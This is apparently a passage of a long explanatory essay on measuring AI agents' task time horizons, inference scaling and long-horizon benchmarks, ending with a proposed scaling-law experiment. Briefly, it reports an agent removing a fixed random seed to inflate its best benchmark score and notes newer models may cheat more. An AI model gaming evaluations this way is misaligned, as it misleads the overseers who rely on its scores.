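Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of those between two and four, and its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the longer group had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training for these because the skills are dangerous. Since the task topics are public, a developer could also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks. This could happen unintentionally, because machine learning and security skills are commercially valuable.

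The post also questions whether the steady exponential trend is a product of METR's method. It reproduced the trend from the models' overall scores, without using data on which tasks each model had solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that very different curves give the same trend. The employee thought the trend came mainly from task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising roughly linearly. The idealised set above behaves the same way, since each additional success in the middle of the range adds the same fraction of a doubling. This answers the objection about the logistic curve, but the trend could still look different with topics that developers care less about.

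METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons across nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, maths contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Many of these figures are rough because METR had to assume the slope of the curve when a benchmark reported only an overall score.

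A time horizon may not make sense in some domains, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so it left video out of the main comparison.

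Epoch AI also warns that applying METR's method to chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, which would have been a poor guide to what else they could do. It asks why people still write their own emails when AI systems seem able to do hour-long tasks. Answering an email about a job may require knowing whether the recipient wants the job and what was said in an earlier conversation. METR compares its self-contained two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the project could do. Agents also do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

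Results from inside OpenAI suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a κ of 0.86, either rate implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's strictest rule. The success rate also varied with the type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI may define success differently from METR, so the two horizons are only roughly comparable.

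METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment and colleagues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

### Longer, or just harder?

Longer tasks tend to need rarer knowledge, have less clear goals and produce more text for the model to keep track of. METR's definition of a task strengthens this connection. Under that definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem.

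In a set like this, success can fall as human time rises even if length has no effect. Suppose that, at every length, a model solves 90% of routine tasks, 50% of specialist tasks and 10% of research tasks. The table shows an invented set with ten tasks at each length.

| Human time | Routine tasks | Specialist tasks | Research tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 2 | 0 | 82% |
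| 4 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18% |

A logistic curve with a horizon of four hours and a κ of 0.73 fits all three success rates exactly. The model would solve 90% of routine 32-hour tasks, but the set contains none, so the curve makes it look as if the model loses track of what it is doing during long tasks.

Now suppose a better model solves 95% of routine tasks, 80% of specialist tasks and 30% of research tasks. Its success rates at the three lengths are 92%, 70% and 40%. Its horizon is about 16 hours, four times the first model's, although length alone doesn't make tasks harder for either model. If the better model used more training compute, a researcher could calculate an exponent from the two horizons, but the exponent would reflect how much compute it takes to learn harder kinds of work. A developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that training a model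 for longer routine tasks takes more compute. The exponent would also change if difficulty rose faster or more slowly with length in the task set.

METR's real tasks vary a lot in difficulty at the same length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance in every run, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Length probably matters too, given the decline Sinha and colleagues found in their addition exercise.

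### Level and slope

Many choices about how to estimate the time people take on tasks multiply every model's horizon by roughly the same factor, so they change the level of the trend but not its slope. For example, METR says replacing the geometric mean of people's times with an ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

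The slope changes when a choice affects strong models differently from weak ones. When METR enlarged its task set, the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times. If GPT-5 had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the exponent calculated from these two models would have risen from 1.2 to 1.8. The larger task set had a smaller effect on the whole trend since 2023, shortening the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

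Counting cheating as success would also make the trend steeper if newer models cheat more. The choice of curve and the noise in task lengths mostly affect models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks, so they matter more for recent trends. Suppose the newest model's measured horizon is twice its true value and the oldest model's is correct. A measured doubling time of 131 days over three years should then be 149 days, and one of 89 days over a single year should be 118. The faster growth since 2024 is therefore less certain than the long-run trend.

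A systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could also change the slope. METR acknowledges that it could misjudge the acceleration in 2025 this way, because most of its longer tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler also mentions that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though the available data can't be used to test this. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical skilled person, and the trend would understate how fast horizons have grown.

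AI's horizon may be shorter on real work than on benchmarks but grow at a similar rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the two is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. But OpenAI also reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. With a κ of 0.86, those gains imply that the 50% horizon doubled every 100 to 120 days, which is close to METR's recent trend. The two results cover different periods and success rates, and the kinds of work researchers gave agents may also have changed.

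## Does success rise predictably with compute spent during the task?

Models have used much more inference compute per task since developers began training them to reason at length, and this may explain part of the growth in METR's time horizons. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for the rising cost. Models now complete larger tasks, which a person would also charge more to do. The compute may also cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

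Inference scaling in this sense cannot continue for long, because a model that costs more per task than a person is rarely worth using.

Redwood sketches how the 50% time horizon grows with the budget for a task. For people it grows in a straight line, since a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much. Redwood expects a model to follow a similar line on short tasks, then to need more and more compute for each further gain in length. In this picture, a better model stays on the line up to longer tasks. Redwood illustrates this with made-up data, and the numbers in the table below are also invented. In the table, a person costs $100 an hour and both models start at 5% of that. The older model leaves the line at one-hour tasks. Beyond that, each doubling of task length takes eight times the compute, a rate Redwood gives as an example for work that is easy to check.

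| Task length (human time) | Human cost | Budget for the older model | Budget for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 (5% of human cost) | $5 (5%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $40 (20%) | $10 (5%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $320 (80%) | $20 (5%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $2,560 (320%) | $40 (5%) |

A user who moves from one-hour tasks with the older model to eight-hour tasks with the newer one pays eight times as much per task, but only 5% of the human cost. Getting the older model to do four-hour tasks takes 64 times its budget for one-hour tasks. On tasks of about four and a half hours, the older model costs as much as a person.

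Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, though it thinks some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from using much more compute productively. A reader suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon. This would require costs for tasks whose length matches the horizon, because the average cost across a test set depends on how many short tasks it contains.

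### Twelve hours on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 addressed the narrower question of how an agent's score rises as it keeps working on the same task. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. On the tasks for which they recorded human effort, experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. While working, an agent can run its own tests and submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback. Zhu and colleagues gave each of five models three 12-hour runs on each task and tracked the best score so far.

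They found that a model's average score over all the tasks closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

This is the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with the starting score set to zero and training compute replaced by the agent's working time, t. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. The table gives the measured scores out of 100 and the fitted constants.

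| Model | Score at 2 hours | At 6 hours | At 12 hours | Fitted ceiling | t_mid (hours) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average. It also fitted longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. When Zhu and colleagues fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs, it predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

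That forecast was fairly easy to get right, because the scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. Over the full runs, the typical error was 0.39 points for this formula and 0.40 for three other S-shaped curves, compared with 0.72 for a score that rises by a constant amount each time the hours double. The data therefore support an S-shaped curve but give little reason to prefer this one.

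The fitted ceilings deserve particular caution. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling in the table but came fourth after 12 hours. If the fitted constants held, it would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 15 days of continuous work, far longer than any of the runs. Zhu and colleagues describe the ceiling, S_max, as the score attainable within the fitted range, not necessarily an absolute limit.

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by supposing that finished parts of a task help the agent complete the rest. For example, a working program makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma makes the next proof easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). It starts slowly because the agent has little to build on, and slows again because little remains to do. To get the formula, they also assume that progress depends on the logarithm of time,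 which would follow if harder parts of a task require searching ever larger spaces. They expect the law to fail where a few bottlenecks hold up everything else, or where tasks reach their midpoints at very different times.

A rising best score could also come from luck, since an agent that makes enough attempts will eventually make a good one. While developing a task based on the game NetHack, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent reach a best score of 1,501 over 311 submissions that averaged 484. The agent had removed a fixed random seed, which made its scores vary more and a lucky one more likely. The researchers revised or excluded the tasks on which they found such exploits. They also compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six separate runs scored 36.1, so the agent gained from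 its earlier work.

### Multiplying the odds

*Long-Horizon Scaling* uses a similar formula to compare models. It combines published EdgeBench scores with the researchers' own runs on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. The analysis covers ten models and 71 tasks in ten categories, but each category includes only four or five of the models.

The formula is a logistic power law, a power law for the odds of the score instead of the score itself. If q is the score as a fraction of full marks, the odds are q/(1 − q), the marks gained divided by the marks missed. The law is

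q/(1 − q) = e^A · (τ/τ_0)^κ

where τ is the share of the time budget used so far and τ_0 is the share used at the first measurement. The constant A sets the starting score and κ sets the growth. (This κ describes growth over time, whereas the κ in METR's curve describes how success falls with task length.) Doubling the time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. This is the *EdgeBench* curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%.

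GLM 5.2's average on 12 AutoLab tasks in system optimisation gives a worked example:

1. It scored 50.6% after a fifth of the budget and 63.5% at the end, so its odds rose from 1.03 to 1.74.
2. Five times the time therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.70.
3. That gives κ = ln(1.70)/ln(5) = 0.33, so each doubling multiplies the odds by 2^0.33, or 1.26.
4. At 60% of the budget, the law predicts a score of 59.5%. The measured score was about 59.9%.

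The same multiplier adds fewer percentage points when the score is already high. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.26 raises a 50% score to 56%, but a 90% score only to 92%.

The law fits DeepSeek V4 Pro much less well on the same tasks. The model's score rose from 31.4% to 50.9%, which gives a κ of 0.51. With that κ, the law predicts a score of 44% at 60% of the budget, but the model had already reached about 49% by then and gained little afterwards.

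*Long-Horizon Scaling* summarises a model's scores on 29 other benchmarks in five numbers and estimates, for each category, how those numbers determine A and κ, instead of fitting A and κ separately for each model. The method allows two models to start at the same score and then improve at different rates. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores, which diverged as the models worked.

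To test the law, the researchers fitted it to early scores and predicted later ones. They used scores from the first 60% of the budget on AutoLab to predict those at 80% and 100%, and scores from the first eight hours on EdgeBench to predict those at ten and twelve hours. The table shows the typical error in points. The average covers all ten categories.

| Forecast | Average | Formal mathematics | System optimisation |
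|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 3.10 | 4.40 | 1.71 |
| A separate logistic curve for each model | 2.52 | 1.86 | 3.97 |
| The shared law, with model identities in place of benchmark scores | 2.66 | 1.66 | 3.41 |
| The shared law with benchmark scores | 2.31 | 1.93 | 3.46 |

On average, the law's error was a quarter smaller than the error from assuming no further change. But assuming no change was more accurate for system optimisation and for systems and software engineering. Averaged over categories, the law explained 84.4% of the variation in later scores. That variation includes differences between models, so the figure partly reflects which models were already ahead.

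The advantage over separate curves is less certain. The researchers chose to use five summary numbers partly by looking at errors on the later scores, which the test was supposed to hold out. When they chose the count from early scores alone, the average error was 2.43 or 2.49, depending on whether the count could differ between categories. Separate curves had an error of 2.52, so the benchmark scores added very little.

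### A smooth average over uneven runs

The average score rose in every interval and every category, but fewer and fewer models improved. *Long-Horizon Scaling* measures, for each task, the share of models that improved. Averaged over the ten categories, that share fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, while the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9.

The average score of ten models rises by one point whether each model gains one point or one model gains ten and the others gain nothing. A user with a single agent would find the gain much less predictable in the second case.

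Some of the fall comes from the choice of intervals. The first interval doubles the time, from two to four hours on EdgeBench and from 20% to 40% of the budget on AutoLab. The last adds only 20% on EdgeBench and 25% on AutoLab. With GLM 5.2's κ of 0.33, the odds grow by 26% in the first AutoLab interval and by about 8% in the last. The law therefore predicts smaller late gains, and when average gains are smaller, fewer models usually improve.

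The number of tasks that improve is not proportional to the average gain, though. When gains are already small, halving a model's average gain cuts the number of improving tasks to about 30% of its previous level, according to a curve the researchers fitted to early intervals. The remaining improvements must then be about 1.7 times as large on average, so late progress comes in fewer but bigger jumps.

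Single runs are probably even more uneven, because the study mostly compares averages of several runs. *EdgeBench* (2026), a summary by the ByteDance Seed team behind the benchmark, describes each model's 402 curves as noisy until averaged. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when it found that its estimate of the source's motion was limiting its total score.

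For this reason, *Long-Horizon Scaling* adjusts the law to a run's recent progress before deciding whether the run should continue. In a replay of recorded results, this rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4% of the final score on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. A much simpler rule based only on recent gains did almost as well on EdgeBench but far worse on AutoLab. Others cannot yet check the AutoLab results because the researchers have not released those runs.

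### When more steps do not help

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such steady rise. Their agents explore one of three artificial worlds to discover its hidden rules, and submit a single answer at the end. In Mystery Grid, an agent moves around a grid and has to work out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. The other two worlds involve transforming sequences of letters and breeding alien organisms.

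GLM-4.5 was tested with budgets of 25, 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 steps, with 32 runs at each budget, except that the alien organisms were not tested at 150 steps. In Mystery Grid, the model's average score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. With the alien organisms, it did best with 25 steps and worse with more. With the letter sequences, its average score peaked at 4.08 with 75 steps.

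The decline in Mystery Grid is weak evidence that extra steps do harm. A correct rule earns 20 points, so the drop from 7.30 to 6.56 equals only slightly more than one correct rule in total across all 32 runs. The results for the alien organisms are stronger evidence, because the score peaked at the smallest budget.

Part of the problem was memory. The software kept at most 200 messages and discarded the oldest. The agent averaged 252 tool calls in Mystery Grid at the largest budget, so it had probably lost some of its early observations by the time it answered. Luo and colleagues got better results when they cleared the history as it approached the limit and told the agent to reread its notes. They also found that agents stuck to their first assumptions, which resembles the self-conditioning on earlier errors in the addition exercise.

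The scoring also differs from that of *EdgeBench*, which counts only an agent's best version. An *EdgeBench* agent that ruins its work in the tenth hour keeps its earlier score. *EdgeBench* agents also receive feedback on their submissions and can return to an earlier version. An agent in *UltraHorizon* has no judge to consult and loses points if it is confused at the end. The two results are therefore compatible, since extra time is more likely to help when an agent can tell which of its attempts was best.

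Luo and colleagues also varied the size of the task by changing the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid, with no limit on exploration. The share of available points that GLM-4.5 earned fell from 34.4% with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five. They conclude that the agent struggles to sustain its reasoning over a long task. But multiplying each percentage by the number of rules gives the equivalent of about 0.34 rules found per run with one rule and 0.28 with two, three, four or five, so adding rules beyond the second made almost no difference to how much the agent discovered. It may simply have stopped after a similar amount of progress each time, in which case the falling percentage reflects how soon it stopped as well as how well it reasoned.

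### Where task length would enter

The regularity in *EdgeBench* and *Long-Horizon Scaling* applies to a category of tasks and a particular set of models. Score growth differs between categories and changes as models improve. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, Zhu and colleagues found that the gain in the first two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A curve measured on one model would therefore have predicted its successors' gains poorly. The method in *Long-Horizon Scaling* could in principle derive a new model's curve from its benchmark scores, but the main forecast test used early scores from the same models.

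Both studies also measure time instead of compute. The two are proportional if an agent uses compute at a steady rate, but an agent may spend an hour waiting for a slow test. Service interruptions also affected GPT-5.4's later hours in *EdgeBench*.

Neither formula contains task length. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of inference compute C, the odds of the score fall with task length L as L^(−m). The odds are then proportional to C^κ · L^(−m), and keeping the score constant takes compute that grows as

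C ∝ L^(m/κ)

With GLM 5.2's κ of 0.33, an m of 0.33 would make the compute a task needs proportional to its length, as on the straight part of Redwood's curve. An m of 1 would make it grow as the cube of length, so a task twice as long would need eight times the compute, as for the older model in the first table. Both values of m produce the same growth over time on a fixed set of tasks, so the curves in these studies cannot distinguish between them. The *EdgeBench* curves average over tasks of very different lengths, and *Long-Horizon Scaling* measures AutoLab time as a share of each task's budget, which hides whether longer tasks need more time.

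## What experiment would reveal a law?

To look for the law Patel asked about, a laboratory could train many models on one artificial task at several lengths and find the least training compute needed to reach a fixed success rate at each length. Existing studies each lack part of this design. Hilton and colleagues lengthened the span over which credit is assigned but not the task, Kim and colleagues lengthened the task but did not measure the compute needed for a fixed success rate, and METR's longer tasks are usually also harder. Schulman doubted that a clean law would appear without a very carefully designed experiment. Most of that care goes into keeping other factors from changing with length.

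### A proposal from 2021

Three researchers proposed a related experiment online in 2021, after DeepMind had trained agents to play many games in XLand, a simulated world that generates its own maps and tasks. They wanted to know how the compute needed to handle unfamiliar games grows as the games get more complex. They planned to keep the training algorithm the same, vary the games' complexity, the model size and the amount of training, and fit a formula for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They fixed the level because game scores have an arbitrary scale, and noted that the same training records could later be used to calculate the compute needed for other levels.

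They measured complexity by the number of possible actions (A), situations (S) and games (G). An agent that memorises an action for every situation in every game has A^(S·G) possible policies. With two actions, three situations and two games, there are 64 policies, and adding a third game raises this to 512. They expected compute to grow much more slowly than this count, because a neural network can treat similar situations alike. They were also unsure whether clean laws existed for such agents.

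The commenter who doubted that longer tasks are always harder suggested adding length to their list, and looked for an environment whose length could be adjusted without changing anything else. Most games failed this test. Ms. Pac-Man keeps resetting, so a long session is many short ones, and playing a thousand games of noughts and crosses before seeing the total score should not be much harder than playing one. In the dungeon game NetHack, early choices matter much later, but success also depends on discovering obscure tricks. The commenter proposed letting small programs decide when the agent earns a reward. The shortest program would reward one move left, the next would require two moves left, and the one after that two left and one right.

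These programs lengthen the task, but the agent also has to learn a longer pattern each time. The board game Hex has a similar problem, because a larger board has more possible positions as well as more moves. It is still an encouraging precedent. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andy Jones in which the law relating playing strength to compute changed predictably with the size of the game.

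### A task that only gets longer

Suppose instead that an agent walks through a row of rooms. Each room has two doors and shows a symbol and a digit, and a fixed table gives the right door for each combination of symbol and digit. The agent earns a reward of 1 after the last room if it chose correctly every time, and 0 otherwise. A long row uses the same table as a short one, so it requires no extra knowledge, and the goal is equally clear. The agent walks to the end even after a wrong choice, because stopping it there would reveal where it went wrong and shorten failed attempts.

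Seven suitable lengths are 4, 10, 25, 64, 160, 400 and 1,000 rooms, a 250-fold range. The laboratory would fit its formulas to the first five and use the last two only to test the predictions.

The experiment should also check that rooms do not get harder in longer rows. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, an untrained model given a correct history chose the right action 42.5% of the time in four-step workflows, but only 36.9% in eight-step and 35.9% in sixteen-step ones, so the steps became somewhat harder for the model in longer workflows. The same test would work for the rooms, and the accuracy should be equal at every length.

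Length here means the number of rooms, not the amount of work the agent does. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) labels Sudoku puzzles in a similar way, by the fewest actions that can solve them. Counting the agent's turns would be misleading, because agents trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on. Those turns should count toward compute, not task length. Measuring length in tokens would be no better. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, runs of the Vending-Bench benchmark exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

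### What to measure

The main result at each length is the least training compute that gives a 50% success rate. Longer rows would need more compute even if learning from a late reward were no harder than learning from an early one, because the agent must be more accurate in each room. If errors are independent, the highest error rate per room that still gives 50% success is 16% for four rooms, 0.43% for 160 rooms and 0.07% for 1,000 rooms. The digit experiment avoided this effect because its target was 99% accuracy at every horizon. Recording the compute needed for a fixed accuracy per room, as well as for a fixed success rate, would separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of later reward.

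As a check, the experiment can also measure an 80% threshold. Reaching 80% on a row requires an error rate about 3.1 times lower than reaching 50% does, the same error rate needed to reach 50% on a row 3.1 times longer. If only accuracy mattered, reaching 80% on 160 rooms would take as much training as reaching 50% on about 500. If the 500-room row takes more, the difference comes from having to train on longer attempts.

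Some runs will never reach the threshold. The laboratory should record these as needing more than their budget, because leaving them out would keep only the lucky runs at long lengths and make long tasks seem to need less than they do.

### Rival forms and their predictions

The laboratory should write down the possible laws before it sees any results. Suppose reaching 50% success takes 1 unit of compute for 4 rooms and 8 units for 160 rooms. The table shows what different formulas would predict, where h is the number of rooms. The proportional law has only one constant, so it can match only one of these two amounts, and the table uses the second.

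| Form | 4 rooms | 25 rooms | 160 rooms | 400 rooms (held out) | 1,000 rooms (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, b·h | 0.2 | 1.3 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
| Affine, a + b·h | 1 | 1.9 | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Power, a·h^k | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 13 | 22 |
| Exponential, a·e^(c·h) | 1 | 1.3 | 8 | 196 | about 580,000 |
| Threshold (affine up to 200 rooms) | 1 | 1.9 | 8 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

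The held-out lengths easily distinguish the exponential law from the others, but they barely help to tell an affine law from a proportional one, because those two laws' predictions for 1,000 rooms differ by less than 10%. The shortest rows do separate the two, because the fixed part of the affine law makes up most of its prediction for them. An experiment with only long tasks could therefore find a clean proportional law and miss the fixed part.

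Separating an affine law from a power law depends on where the lengths lie. On logarithmic axes, the affine law's slope rises from 0.2 at h = a/4b to 0.8 at h = 4a/b, while a power law's stays the same. Over this 16-fold range, the comparison works out as follows:

1. The affine law gives costs of 1.25a at the short end and 5a at the long end.
2. A power law through those two points has an exponent of ln(4)/ln(16), or 0.5.
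3. In the middle, at h = a/b, the power law predicts 2.5a and the affine law 2a.

The 25% gap is the largest in the range, and a power law fitted to all the points would roughly halve it by spreading the error across them. Over a fourfold range, from a/2b to 2a/b, the largest gap is only 6%. It is also 6% over a 16-fold range that lies entirely above a/b, from 4a/b to 64a/b. The experiment therefore needs at least a 16-fold range around a/b, and a pilot has to find a/b first. The five lengths used for fitting span a 40-fold range, which is enough if a/b is between 16 and 40 rooms, and in the table it is about 18.

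The laboratory should state in advance how large a prediction error it will accept, such as 20% at 400 rooms. A good fit within the fitted range would not show which law is right, since the two rival formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* both fitted the same training curves almost perfectly. With the table's numbers, a 20% limit would reject the power law if the affine law were true. If every form failed, a + b·h^k might describe all the results, but its three constants would have been chosen after seeing them, so it would have to be tested at new lengths.

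With a power law, a developer could predict the compute needed for long tasks directly from results on short ones. With an affine law, the developer would also need to know the task length at which the fixed part is no longer most of the total. With an exponential law, training directly on tasks beyond some length would be infeasible. With a threshold, more compute would not help, so the developer would have to change the method.

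A threshold can also come from something other than training. In *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), a video model solved mazes by generating a clip of the route. It reliably solved paths of up to nine steps, even on large grids, but fewer than 10% of those with 13 or more. A constant error rate per step cannot explain this drop, because a model that solved 90% of nine-step paths would still solve 86% of 13-step paths. The paper suggests that the cause may be a limit on how long a path fits into a single generation. An experiment on training compute therefore has to leave the agent ample room to finish the longest task.

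### The learning-rate schedule

Developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule during a training run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that using the same schedule for every run can make training on less data look less effective than it is. This had happened in an earlier study of language models, which used a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens. A model measured partway through that schedule still has a high learning rate, so it does worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point.

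The earlier study recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size on four schedules, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. They concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

In the room experiment, sharing one learning-rate schedule across compute budgets would make the curve too flat. Short rows would reach 50% success early in the schedule, while the learning rate was still high, and would appear to need more compute than they do. Long rows would reach it near the end, where the overestimate is small. In the example above, doubling the apparent compute needed for 4 rooms would lower the exponent between 4 and 160 rooms from 0.56 to 0.38. Each compute budget therefore needs its own run with its own schedule.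 *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero works best for language models with a budget fixed in advance, but a laboratory would have to check this for reinforcement learning.

The learning-rate schedule was not the main reason the two studies disagreed. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result and corrected one thing at a time. On one dataset, the exponent for the best model size started at 0.84. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to each budget lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other training settings for each model size then gave 0.50, even with a learning rate that stayed constant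 after the warm-up. Matching the schedule to each budget is still worthwhile because it substantially improved the models, but a laboratory that corrected only the schedule could still get the wrong exponent.

Warm-up is especially likely to mislead a test for an affine law. If every run begins with 100,000 interactions in which the model learns little, the number of interactions required rises by 100,000 at every length, and the fit can't distinguish this increase from the constant a. The laboratory would have to shorten the warm-up until the fitted constant stopped changing.

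### Batches, model sizes and seeds

Batch size needs tuning at each length, as it did in the digit experiment, because a bad setting would look like an effect of length. A batch that suits 4 rooms may be too small for 400, and a batch large enough for 400 would waste compute on 4.

Tuning everything at full scale would take a lot of compute, but Zheng and colleagues showed a way to use less. At each of seven budgets, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four model sizes. They fitted formulas to the best settings at small budgets and used the formulas to choose settings at a larger one. In StarPilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best settings they found scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. A laboratory could tune on short rows in the same way and check the forecast at one long length.

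Training must also process long enough stretches of experience. Hilton and colleagues used stretches of 512 timesteps, twice their longest horizon. If training cut a 1,000-room row into pieces of 16 rooms, it would rely on a learned prediction of the reward at the end of each piece, and errors in that prediction would affect the result.

All the models should come from one family, so that they differ only in size. At each length and budget, the laboratory would fit a parabola to performance against the logarithm of model size and take its peak, as both Hoffmann's and Zheng's groups did. Picking the best run instead would favour lucky ones. Six sizes is a sensible minimum. A parabola has three constants, so six sizes leave three extra points to check the fit, while four leave only one.

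The peak also has to lie inside the range of model sizes tested. In the affine example, compute rises 46-fold from 4 rooms to 1,000. The best model size then grows about sevenfold if it scales as compute to the power 0.5, or about 21-fold if the exponent is 0.8. Six model sizes, each three times the one before, cover a 243-fold range, which leaves a margin at both ends. Runs must continue until the larger models reach the efficient frontier, which the larger digit networks never did at long horizons. Otherwise, small models look best for long tasks only because the large ones stopped training too soon.

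The experiment needs several random seeds because an affine law and a power law differ so little. Suppose runs that differ only in their seed vary by 30% in the compute they need. The average of three runs then has a typical error of 17%, which is too large to reliably detect a 25% gap at a single length, while the average of ten has an error of about 9%. Three seeds could be enough for a survey of all the lengths and model sizes, but the lengths around a/b and the best model sizes would need about ten.

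### Separating the parts of length

Longer natural tasks usually have more steps, later and rarer rewards, more dependence between steps, and more text to keep track of. They may also offer more chances to repair a mistake. In the room task, researchers could vary each of these separately.

| Property | Basic version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 4 to 1,000 rooms | The main comparison |
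| Delay of reward | Reward straight after the last room | Empty rooms with one door before the reward |
| Sparsity of reward | One reward for the whole row | A reward after every tenth room |
| Dependence between steps | Each room shows the digit it needs | The agent has to work out the digit from the previous room |
| Context length | Short room descriptions | Irrelevant text in every room |
| Chance of recovery | A wrong door rules out the reward | The agent can go back and choose again |

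The changes can still interfere with one another. Adding empty rooms delays the reward but also gives the agent more text to read, so the laboratory would have to shorten the other descriptions to keep the total length the same. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between sessions. It notes that research often confuses the three. In this experiment, a model whose text window is too small would fail on long rows no matter how well it had learned the rules.

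If the resources an agent needed rose with the number of rooms but hardly changed with delay, credit assignment over long gaps would not be the main problem. If letting the agent go back through a wrong door removed most of the increase, the increase would come mainly from errors that the agent cannot repair. A developer could then reduce the resources needed for long tasks by making more mistakes reversible.

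### From scratch, from a pretrained model, and with a curriculum

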